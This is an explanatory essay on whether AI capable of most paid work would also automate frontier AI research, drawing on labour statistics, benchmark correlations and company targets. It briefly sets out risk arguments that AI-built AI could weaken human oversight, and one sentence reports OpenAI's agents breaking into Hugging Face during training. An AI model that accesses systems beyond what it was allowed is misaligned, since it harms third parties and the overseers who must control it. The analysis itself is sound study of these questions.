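# Whether automating most paid work includes automating frontier AI research

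## What is claimed, and why "most paid work" does not settle it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can handle the wide range of intellectual tasks people handle, rather than a single task such as chess. Researchers have never agreed on where it begins. Many forecasters, and some of the companies that build AI, count AI as general once it can do most paid work. Frontier AI research, the science and engineering that make the most capable AI systems more capable, is one kind of paid work. It happens mostly inside a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

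Few people do frontier AI research, but it features heavily in arguments about the dangers of AI. If AI can do the research by which AI improves, progress may speed up and people may lose control of it. AI that could do every job except AI research would raise different problems. Writers often reason that AI able to do most paid work would thereby be able to do frontier AI research. This is the inclusion claim. The argument for it is that AI will do most paid work and AI research is paid work, so AI will do AI research.

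### From "all" to "most"

With "all" in the first premise the argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion has to be true if the premises are. No kind of paid work can escape a machine that does all of it. With "most" the argument is invalid. Most countries have a coastline and Switzerland is a country, but Switzerland has no coastline. In the same way, someone can accept that AI will do 60%, 90% or 99% of paid work and deny, without contradiction, that AI research falls in that part. (A question about when machines could do all the tasks of an AI researcher, which some surveys put to experts, avoids the gap because it names the job.)

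The argument is stronger as a statement of probability. If AI has taken over 99% of jobs, a job picked at random from the old list has a 99% chance of being automated. At 51%, the chance is only slightly better than even. But AI research is not a randomly picked job. People do it on computers, it is well funded, and the companies that employ the researchers also build the AI, all of which would favor early automation. It also requires originality and rare skills, which would favor late automation. The percentage of jobs automated is therefore not enough to reliably estimate the chance that AI research is among them.

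The argument therefore needs a further premise about what kind of work AI research is. One candidate is that any AI with abilities broad enough for most paid work would also have the abilities that research requires, such as programming, reading, planning and learning from failed attempts. Another is that the remaining jobs will be ones that are hard to automate for reasons that don't apply to research, for example because they require manual work or because customers want a human. Either premise might be true, but both are empirical claims, and neither follows from a definition of AGI.

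### What "most" could measure

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known economic definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman published in 2026 focus less on a future AGI and more on the present.

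OpenAI does not specify whether "most" in its charter refers to workers, wages or hours. Workers are the obvious unit, and counting them gives the most weight to the most common jobs. In the United States, these are home health and personal care aides (4.3 million), followed by retail salespersons and fast food and counter workers (3.9 million each), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Counting wages gives more weight to higher-paid jobs. Managers hold about 7% of the jobs in the bureau's figures and earn about 15% of the wages, while fast food and counter workers hold 2.5% of the jobs and earn a little over 1%. Counting hours is closer to counting workers but gives part-time jobs less weight.

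Many economists prefer to analyze automation by task, since technology tends to take over parts of a job before the whole job. The choice of unit can change the answer a great deal. In its review of attempts to predict automation, the research institute Epoch AI describes a 2013 study by Frey and Osborne, who asked AI researchers which whole occupations machines could soon take over. They concluded that about half of US employment was at high risk. Three years later, Arntz and colleagues looked at tasks within occupations and put the high-risk share at 9% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

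Counting by tasks has another weakness when applied to AI research, because the total depends on how finely the work is divided. The US Labor Department's occupational database has no entry for frontier AI researchers. The nearest, as Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out, is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", with 15 broadly worded tasks. Epoch AI's own list for AI research has more than sixty. On an unweighted count, replacing the first list with the second would make AI research four times as large a part of the economy's tasks without any change in what researchers do.

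The charter's wording does not exclude physical work. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, classified every US occupation and found that people could do 37% of jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. So AI that worked only through a computer could do all of those jobs, including AI research, and still not do most paid work, whether measured by jobs or by wages. Meeting the economic definition may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for automating AI research.

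OpenAI's own benchmark for valuable work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), leaves out the physical part. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations, chosen because they had the largest total wages in each of the nine sectors that contribute over 5% of US output. Together these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, a little over a quarter of US wages. Selecting by total wages tends to exclude small professions, however well paid, and *GDPval* left out several sciences. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) extends the benchmark with 36 more occupations, including bioinformatics scientists and environmental scientists.

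At the other extreme, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes "self-sufficient AI" in the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. These are AI systems that, connected to mines, factories, chip plants and robots, could keep growing in number without any human labour. This threshold requires far more of machines in the physical world than the charter does. Yet even these machines could maintain and copy themselves without doing research on better designs.

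### Ten thousand people

Rough arithmetic shows how small a part of the economy frontier AI research is. Suppose that 10,000 people do this research, all of them in the United States, and that each earns $1 million a year. No official statistic counts these people, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put the number of researchers at frontier companies in the thousands, so the headcount has the right order of magnitude. The pay figure is a deliberately generous guess.

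Good data exist for the whole workforce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports 163.6 million people employed in October 2026, counting each person once and including the self-employed. The bureau's employer survey for May 2025 reports 155.5 million wage and salary jobs at a mean annual wage of $69,770. Multiplying these gives $10.85 trillion, but the wage figure excludes overtime and many bonuses. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic income* (2026) reports a larger total for 2025 wages and salaries, $12.97 trillion.

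| What is counted | US total | Share of 10,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| People in work | 163.6 million | 0.006% |
| Wage and salary jobs | 155.5 million | 0.006% |
| Weekly hours (assuming 60 per researcher and the private-sector average of 34.4 for everyone) | 5.6 billion | 0.011% |
| Wages, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics | $10.85 trillion | 0.09% |
| Wages, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis | $12.97 trillion | 0.08% |

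One per cent of American workers is 1.6 million people, more than 160 times the assumed number of frontier researchers. AI could therefore take over 99% of work, by any unit in the table, without replacing any of these researchers. Only very large errors in the assumptions would change this. With 100,000 researchers at the same pay, their share of wages would still be under 1%, and the original 10,000 would each need to earn almost $11 million a year to reach 1%.

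The arithmetic shows that this is possible, but not how likely it is. It also depends on reading "economically valuable" as "well paid". Someone who valued AI research by what it might later add to output, rather than by this year's salaries, could give it a far larger weight, and "most economically valuable work" might then be hard to reach without it. But that reading includes AI research in the definition by stipulation, and labour statistics would no longer show whether AI had met the definition.

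### What "automate" could mean

"Automating" is as vague as "most". Feasible automation means that a machine could do the work as well as people and more cheaply, whether or not anyone uses it. Actual automation means that machines do the work in practice, which also requires permission, integration and resources. The two can be far apart. In GDPval, experts in each occupation compared finished work without knowing whether a person or a model had made it, and in 2025 they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that newer models caught up with the professionals within months, but that the effects on the economy remained muted.

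Part of the reason is that the benchmark covers less than the jobs do, and another part is delay. A Carnegie Endowment paper observes that forecasts about jobs depend on prices, how fast AI spreads, and how firms and workers adapt, as well as on what AI can do. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the outside world limits the speed of AI progress. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, his conversation with Cotra, gives the examples of self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, whose makers can correct failures only after they occur in real use, and the public may be reluctant to serve as test subjects.

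Because of such delays, AI could take over two kinds of work in a different order from the one in which it becomes able to do them. AI might become able to keep a hospital's accounts before it can do AI research, but the hospital might still take ten years to hand the accounts over. An AI company needs the consent of far fewer people to automate its own research. So a prediction that AI *could* do most paid work has different implications for AI research than a prediction that it *will be doing* most paid work. A forecaster who switches between the two can conclude either that automating most paid work includes automating AI research or that it doesn't.

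Jobs also differ from tasks. Technology has transformed the work of secretaries and software engineers, as Epoch AI remarks in its review, without abolishing either occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what partial automation is worth when a person stays responsible for the result. Their experts needed 404 minutes for an average task, and GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, was about 90 times as fast. But an expert then spends 109 minutes checking the model's work, and does the whole task again whenever the model's version is not good enough. The expected time is

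model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time.

With a win rate of 39%, this comes to roughly 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The ninetyfold gain shrinks to a saving of about 11%.

Epoch AI proposes a scale for AI research that runs from 0, where AI adds nothing to a task, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 4, the AI completes most of the task and a person supervises, corrects and approves. A laboratory with every task at 4 could fairly say that machines do most of its research, but it would still need its researchers. It could do without them only if every task were at 5, and takeover arguments that depend on people dropping out of the process require something close to that.

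Finally, "outperform humans" could mean outperforming the average worker, a seasoned professional or the best in the field. The professionals in GDPval had 14 years of experience on average, which is a demanding standard for most occupations, and a machine that matches a typical accountant can replace one. Research may be different. If a few exceptional people are responsible for most of the progress at the frontier, AI as good as the median researcher would add a lot of labor but perhaps few important ideas. Running many copies of the AI might partly make up for this. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, a single company's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. But that estimate assumes expert-level ability, so it cannot show that AI good enough for most jobs would have it.

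The GDPval tasks were also fully specified, with the background supplied. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that relies heavily on unwritten know-how, proprietary software or communication between people. GPT-5 did worse when they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, so that it had to work out what to do and where to look. Much of a researcher's work starts with even shorter instructions.

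### The possible orders

Machines could take over AI research before they take over most other work. Chan and colleagues think this may well happen, because the research is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, and automating it would give a company a large advantage over its competitors. The inclusion claim would then be true only in the weak sense that AI able to do most paid work could already do the research. Its ability at other jobs would not be the reason. Alternatively, AI could become able to do research at about the same time as other skilled work, if both depend on one broad set of abilities. The word "thereby" in the inclusion claim describes this second case.

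Frontier AI research could also be automated late, with people still working out how to build the next model after machines have taken over bookkeeping, lorry driving and contract drafting. Or people could keep some part of the research permanently. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* forecasts that AI doing AI research will set the pace of progress within a few years, and it also describes a lasting human role in "deciding what is worth doing". These are compatible if machines do nearly all the research work and people still choose its aims, either because machines choose badly or because people refuse to give up the choice.

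The order matters to arguments about AI risk because many of them depend on a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, an idea the statistician I. J. Good set out in the 1960s. Chan and colleagues argue that such a loop could leave society too little time to adapt, weaken human oversight of AI, and erode the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another. If AI automates research first, all of this could begin while nearly everyone still has a job, so people would get no warning from unemployment figures. It could also happen largely out of public view, since companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them. If AI automates research late, people would live for some time with AI that does most of the economy's work before the loop began. They would have longer to learn how such systems fail, though by then they would also have given them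 control over much more of the world.

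## The view that AI research is one more job

On this view, AI research takes the same abilities as the work of an accountant, a lawyer or a project manager, so AI that could do most paid work could also do the research that improves AI.

### The general-ability argument

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, begins his argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* with ordinary jobs. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said she had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks the researcher overlooked why human workers are valuable. Each lab prepares its slides differently, the next small task will be different, and building a training procedure for every such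 task would not be worthwhile. People learn these tasks from a brief explanation or from their own experience. Patel concludes that nobody can automate "even a single job" by giving a model a fixed set of skills in advance.

If he is right, AI that could replace most professionals would have to learn on the job, plan over months, recover from its errors and handle problems nobody had prepared it for, as professionals do. Researchers do these things too. Their projects can run for months, many experiments fail, and no manual contains the answer. *Real AGI*, an online essay, argues that such abilities depend on one another. For example, thinking about a subject outside the training data requires learning during use, and gathering useful new information almost requires some freedom to act.

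Patel also doubts that AI research could be automated before other jobs. He finds it "super implausible" that an automated researcher would discover how to build AGI while lacking the basic learning abilities of a child. If ordinary jobs and research both require these abilities, AI should become capable of both at about the same time. A commenter on his essay disagrees, arguing that AI that wrote all the code and helped analyse results might speed up research so much that human-like learning would take only a few more years to develop.

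Other supporters argue from what AI research involves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls the job "fairly straightforward" in the "From AGI to Superintelligence" chapter of *Situational Awareness*. An AI researcher reads the literature, comes up with questions or ideas, runs experiments to test them, interprets the results and starts again. All of this happens on a computer, so AI could do it without a robot. Aschenbrenner adds that some of the biggest advances of the past decade were very simple, such as the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output.

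Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the field's routine similarly in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He says people take a system that works, make some part of it larger, see what breaks, find an engineering fix and then enlarge it again. He calls much of this "meat and potatoes" engineering. But he also thinks that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, and that it isn't clear how much of research, as distinct from engineering, AI can automate.

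Researchers' careers are further evidence that the work does not require a rare, separate ability. About half of Anthropic's technical staff had no previous experience of machine learning, and its engineers do a lot of research, according to the company's recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. When Andy Jones surveyed the technical staff in the company's early days, 12 of the 24 had doctorates: nine in physics, two in philosophy, one in biology and none in computer science.

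This shows that ability carries over from physics to AI research. It is much weaker evidence that ability at bookkeeping or contract drafting carries over, because a physicist who changes field brings mathematics, programming and years of research practice. The company also chose these people from a large pool of applicants. And skills may go together in people for reasons that do not apply to machines.

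### The drop-in remote worker

The argument depends heavily on the form that automation takes, and is strongest for what Aschenbrenner in 2024 called the "drop-in remote worker". In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he compares GPT-4, then a leading model, to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago. He thought three improvements would turn it into a colleague.

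The model would first need to absorb what a new employee absorbs in the first month, such as the company's documents, message history and code. It would then need to work for much longer at a stretch. Aschenbrenner equates a few hundred tokens (the word fragments a model produces) with a few minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens with several months. GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently. Finally, the model would need to use a computer as people do, including video calls, e-mail and ordinary office software. Such a model could join a company, learn how things are done there, and spend weeks finishing a large project alone.

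Aschenbrenner expects such a worker to automate "all the jobs that could be done remotely". AI research is one of those jobs, so the argument is valid because its premise covers all remote jobs, not just most of them. He also says that by AGI he means AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. That definition makes the inclusion claim true automatically, but leaves open whether companies will succeed in building such a system.

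In his account, weaker models take a great deal of effort to fit into a company's work, so companies may still be fitting them in when the drop-in worker arrives. Because the drop-in worker takes little effort to fit in, many remote jobs, including AI research, could then be automated in quick succession. Most paid work would still need people, since most jobs are not remote.

The argument is weakest if automation arrives as thousands of narrow products. One might prepare tax returns, another answer customers' calls and another drive lorries. Together they could do most paid work, but they could not run a research project, either alone or combined. AI as a whole would then have met the economic definition of AGI without automating frontier AI research.

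Companies sell general models, but Patel points out that a supply chain now builds exercises to teach these models particular skills, such as navigating a web page or making a financial model in Excel. He quotes Beren Millidge, who compares this to the era of expert systems, when companies paid specialists to turn their knowledge into programs. Patel argues that a model that learned as people do would not need these exercises, since people do not rehearse every piece of software they might one day use.

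Patel writes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the companies are betting that practice on millions of tasks with checkable answers will produce a general problem-solver, able to make progress for weeks on an open-ended task. He considers it an open empirical question whether the bet will succeed.

### Scores that rise together

If AI systems have a common underlying ability, a model that does well on one kind of test should also do well on other kinds. Researchers check this with factor analysis and the closely related principal component analysis. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale each column to have a variance of 1. They then find the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. With twelve benchmarks, the total variance is 12. The best sum would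 account for little more than 1 of the 12 if the scores were unrelated, and for all 12 if every benchmark ranked and spaced the models identically.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this to a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard had scores on all twelve benchmarks for 96 model configurations, each being one model at one effort setting. The first component had a variance of 9.53 out of a total of 12, or 79.4%. Zhu compared the results with random tables of the same shape to test for further dimensions. The second component had a variance of 0.91, well below the 1.57 that chance alone could produce, so the test retained only one factor.

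Four of the twelve benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid work. They did not form a separate group under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. When Zhu withheld one of the four and averaged a model's scores on the other eleven benchmarks, the average predicted about 77% of the variance in the withheld scores. A three-factor summary raised this to 81%. So models that do better on academic tests also tend to do better on simulated professional work, which is roughly what one would expect from the general-ability argument.

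Epoch AI reached a similar result with other data. Its Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model. Across the pairs of benchmarks that Epoch AI could compare, the median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed nearly as well (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a first component that accounts for about half the variance, a smaller share than Zhu found. Many scores in its table were missing and had to be estimated.

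Most estimates of the variance explained by a single factor are high. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the share at 65.6%. But Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and the largest explained only 33%. A set of similar tests will produce a single factor, and the *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to collections of tests that are not diverse enough.

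### Why an untested skill need not follow

None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks measures frontier AI research. They cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long texts, following instructions and the four kinds of simulated work. Any conclusion about frontier AI research drawn from them depends on the assumption that the common factor extends to it.

The raw correlations make the common factor look stronger than it is, because newer AI models are better at nearly everything. Zhu found that release date explained about half the variation in the main factor. After the effect of date was removed, the factor was still sizeable, but its share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 configurations, that drop could be due to chance.

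Even a strong common factor in benchmark scores has two possible causes, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so raising it improves everything at once. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that do many things and developers pay for progress on each. The scores would look about the same in both worlds. Ilić and Gignac similarly ask in their subtitle whether the pattern indicates general intelligence or achievement.

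In the deep world, AI good enough for most jobs could also do AI research. In the contingent world, it could do research only if someone had trained it for research. AI companies have strong reasons to do so, and they might well succeed, but the research ability would then come from that training rather than from ability at other jobs.

Two abilities can also be correlated across models when only one has reached the level a job requires. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that time horizons on tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, but were growing at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year. At that rate, computer use trails by about 2.7 to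 3.3 years. Research ability could likewise rise with general ability and still reach the required level years after AI had taken over most other work.

### Uneven ability

Researchers call the pattern of strengths and weaknesses in today's AI "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The failures are confined to particular tasks and hard to predict, so a high average score is a poor guide to how well AI will do a given task. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) adds that competence varies with a model's size and how a task is specified.

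Epoch AI found some evidence of this in its own data. A second, much smaller component separated models that were good at acting on a computer but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the reverse profile. Epoch AI called this component "Claudiness" because the first group were mostly Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence for the contingent world.

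Supporters of the general-ability argument can reasonably reply that these observations come from models that cannot yet do most jobs. AI that could do most jobs would have overcome many of these models' weaknesses, and if it learned on the job, it could correct others as it met them. This reply is weaker if developers remove weaknesses one at a time, by training on each. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that progress is fastest where a model can attempt the same task thousands of times in parallel, as in coding, and slow where it can't, as in running a business or winning an election. Much of AI research resembles coding in this respect, but choosing a research direction does not when its value becomes clear only a year later.

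### The best in the profession

Frontier researchers are also among the most capable people in their profession. Patel observes that people differ enormously in the value they add to knowledge work, and that the best AI researchers are worth billions of dollars to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He warns that anyone who compares AI with the median person will overestimate what AI can contribute.

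Aschenbrenner argues the other side, but he provides some of the best material for this objection. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he quotes the AI researcher Jason Wei, who says that people who can intuitively get the dozens of details of a large experiment right the first time are "10-100x" researchers. He also reports that his friend James Bradbury asked why, if more research effort would speed up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning don't contribute more to the frontier companies' progress. Part of the reason may be that academics lack the companies' computers and inside knowledge. But if part of it is talent, even AI as good as a typical machine-learning researcher would fall short of what frontier research needs.

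Aschenbrenner replies that intuition comes from practice. An intern at a frontier company told him that a senior researcher kept turning down proposed experiments because years of trying things out on models had taught him to predict the results. Aschenbrenner argues that AI could develop such intuition by reading the entire literature, learning from every experiment that any of its copies ran, and training to predict the outcomes of millions more. This is plausible if AI learns from experience as efficiently as the senior researcher did. But Patel estimates that today's models learn about a millionth as efficiently as a person during training, and the largest experiments are too expensive to repeat often.

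AI is also unlikely to stop at the level of the typical professional once it gets there. This suggests that AI would be able to do research soon after it could do most jobs, whereas the inclusion claim is that it would reach both points at the same time. Aschenbrenner himself allows that the last 10% of an AI researcher's job might be especially hard to automate and might add a couple of years.

### The premise the view needs

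To get from most paid work to AI research, the view needs a bridging premise, an extra premise that connects the two. The premise has to rule out automation by many narrow products, and it has to cover how much ability AI would have as well as what kind. The benchmark correlations give some support to the part about kind and very little to the part about level. Stated exactly, the premise is:

On this view, any AI that could do most paid work as well as people and more cheaply would do so through general abilities: learning on the job, planning over months, recovering from errors and handling new problems. It would have these abilities to the degree that frontier AI research demands, so it could take up that research as a new employee does, without training designed for it.

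## The view that AI research will be automated first

AI companies can train AI for research directly, rather than waiting for research ability to emerge from ability at other jobs. Many people in the field expect this to succeed before AI can do most other work. In September 2026, Chan and 21 colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote that AI research "may well" come first. They gave four reasons: the work is mainly digital, it has many clear measures of success, automating it would bring a major competitive edge, and AI companies have unmatched data on, and expertise in, their own workflows.

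### Digital work with a score

Because AI research happens on computers, a company can copy an experiment, restart it from any point and run hundreds of versions at once. It can also use an improved AI system in the next round of research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, reports that automation has advanced faster in computational and formal fields, where results are machine-readable and easy to check, than in wet-lab biology, medicine or the social sciences.

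AI research is more digital than nursing or plumbing, which is a reason to expect it to be automated sooner. This reason doesn't apply to bookkeeping or contract drafting, which are about as digital. AI research might differ from office work in that a computer can score many of its results.

A score matters because companies can train on it. Suppose the task is to make a program run faster without changing its output. The model makes several attempts, and a test program gives each one a 1 if it succeeds and a 0 if it fails. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to repeat the steps that led to high scores and less likely to repeat the others. Researchers call this reinforcement learning. In a common version, the direction and strength of the adjustment depend on

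advantage of an attempt = its score − the average score of all attempts at that task.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution, and the model can find solutions that no person would have thought of. But if all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The company therefore needs a steady supply of tasks that the model can sometimes solve.

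Chan and colleagues attribute recent progress in mathematics and coding partly to this kind of feedback. They expect such feedback to become more important, because the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, and people may struggle to demonstrate tasks at which AI surpasses them. In AI research, agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) can quickly test whether a change helped. In biology, the same check may require a slower, noisier and more expensive experiment.

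Much of a researcher's day fits this description. Paleka (2025), in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, lists tasks such as turning instructions into code, running experiments and fixing small failures, looking for bugs, spotting anomalies in data, and flagging runs that go wrong. He thinks companies have clear ways to produce many scored examples of each. For instance, they could plant a bug in working code and check whether the model finds it.

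### Why companies would start with themselves

AI companies have a commercial reason to automate their own research first. A company that speeds up its research gets a better model sooner, and that model may be better at further research as well as at work the company can sell, such as bookkeeping and programming. Its competitors have the same incentive, so a company that holds back risks falling behind, even if it would prefer everyone to slow down. The Information describes the automated researcher as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

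Paleka goes further and says that every company serious about winning the race is trying to automate one job, AI research. He argues that the industry is too small to have many priorities, and that this is why nearly all the competent agents of 2025 were coding agents.

AI companies also have the data they need to train models to do AI research. Their researchers produce code changes, experiment settings, results (including failures) and discussions of what to try next. Paleka points out that much of the work is typing, so companies can record it and train models to imitate it. The companies also know where projects get stuck and can train models for those tasks. To automate a hospital's administration, the same company would have to obtain the hospital's records, learn what good work looks like there and find people qualified to judge it.

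Each of the four reasons also applies to other work. Banks keep detailed records too, and software for any customer is digital and testable. The argument is that AI research has all these advantages together. But the competitive edge explains only why companies will try hard to automate AI research, and they may still fail.

### From an essay to a target date

Aschenbrenner expected all remote jobs to become automatable in quick succession, but in *Situational Awareness* (2024) he treated AI research as a special case. Some people doubted that AI could soon do everything, given how hard robotics is. He replied that AI only needed to do AI research.

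In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research in order to beat its American and Chinese competitors. It develops AI that outperforms the best human programmers and, some months later, AI that outperforms the best human researchers, while most people elsewhere are still working. The scenario shows how the incentives could produce the order that Chan and colleagues expect, but it is not evidence that this will happen.

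OpenAI has since set public target dates for automating AI research. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman described plans for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025). Pachocki gave the researcher's target date as March 2028.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal by its own measurements and was making "strong progress" towards the March 2028 target. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities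 and judge which ideas to pursue. In a November 2026 update, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI still calls humans "central" to AI development and estimates that agents complete 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours on their own.

The target roughly matches one measured trend. Chan and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, it would double six times in the 18 months between September 2026 and March 2028, growing from three working days to 192, or about nine months of work. However, the trend comes from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI completes only half the time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanically scored tests favor clear-cut tasks. He calculates that the length of real research tasks that AI could complete reliably inside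 OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implies.

OpenAI wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision, and says it does not necessarily want rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors. Safety problems could also delay the work. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

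### What an unchanged job market would tell us

If AI research is automated first, the fact that AI hasn't taken over many other jobs doesn't show that automated research is far away. AI might automate its own research before it can do those jobs, or before anyone has adapted it to them. People sometimes infer that automated research is far away because they assume that AI capable of it would already have taken over many other jobs.

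An observation favors one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under that hypothesis. Suppose AI research will be automated before other jobs, and the chance of seeing low unemployment today is 95% if that will happen in two years and 99% if it will take twenty. Seeing low unemployment then multiplies the odds of the two-year hypothesis by 95/99, or 0.96, which barely changes them. Now suppose AI research is one more job, so that many jobs would already be gone two years before its automation. The chance of low unemployment today under the two-year hypothesis might then be only 30%, still compared with 99% under the twenty-year one, and the same observation would cut the odds to less than a third. These percentages are invented, but they show that how reassuring low unemployment is depends on whether AI research will be automated before other jobs.

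By the same reasoning, low unemployment is not a sign that automated research is near. If a forecast defines AGI in economic terms and predicts that AI will be able to do most paid work in 2045, then on this view 2045 is only the latest date for automated research, which could come many years earlier.

Better evidence would come from inside the AI companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report what share of research contributions AI produces and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. OpenAI also wants companies to be required to publish such indicators.

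### Where the money is

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who wrote for Epoch AI, argue that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work rather than research. On the rough figures used earlier, a company that captured 1% of American wages by automating ordinary jobs would take in over $100 billion a year, ten times the total pay of 10,000 frontier researchers, so a company guided only by revenue would automate ordinary work first.

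Defenders of the research-first view can answer that research can be worth more than the salaries of the people who do it. A discovery that allowed the company to capture 2% of wages instead of 1% would be worth another $100 billion a year, however little the discoverers earned. OpenAI's researchers already put a high value on automation. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute, though the question was hypothetical.

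This answer still leaves companies with reasons to automate ordinary jobs. They need money to pay for the computers they use for research. Paleka himself makes an exception for automating other jobs to earn money or attract investors, and that is a large exception for a company with enormous bills. Customers also tell the company where its AI fails at ordinary jobs.

The companies' heavy investment in coding does not show which motive is stronger, because coding agents both sell well and speed up research. A company's choices when the two motives conflict would be better evidence, such as whether it assigns engineers to a product for accountants or to a tool for its own researchers. Erdil and Barnett's point weakens the argument from incentives, but it does not affect the arguments that AI research is digital and that its results are easy to score.

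### Steady progress in research, sudden change elsewhere

Paleka agrees that companies put AI research first, but he expects it to be automated gradually. Many capable people work on the problem constantly, so he thinks it would be odd if they had left easy gains unused. He therefore expects progress to come only as fast as their methods improve.

Other jobs have had less of this attention. Models may already have some of the abilities these jobs require, without anyone having tried to bring them out. Paleka expects that once AI research is automated, companies will turn to other work and automate it quickly, so a teacher or a fiction writer would experience a more abrupt change than a researcher. Before that, he expects publicly available models to perform far below their potential at tasks unrelated to AI research for a year or two.

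If he is right, companies could seriously try to automate AI research before any other job, but fully automate it only shortly before many others. Unemployment could then rise abruptly.

The argument for gradual progress depends on steady effort bringing steady results. But a new training method can produce a sudden jump, and removing the last step that requires a person could speed up a process that people had been slowing down. Paleka says he does not know whether progress will be smooth all the way, and thinks this depends on how much factors other than research come to limit it.

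His prediction of quick automation elsewhere is also uncertain. He believes the abilities AI still lacks are specialised and largely unrelated, so each kind of work would need its own data and training exercises. Automated researchers might produce these quickly for digital jobs. For a job like teaching, they might need to wait a school year to learn whether a method worked, and schools could take much longer to adopt it.

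### Results that nobody can score quickly

A score is most useful for training when it arrives soon and measures the right thing. Research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from results, often lacks such a score. Paleka says nobody really knows how to train AI for taste, because the results that show whether an idea was good are few and come long after someone proposed it.

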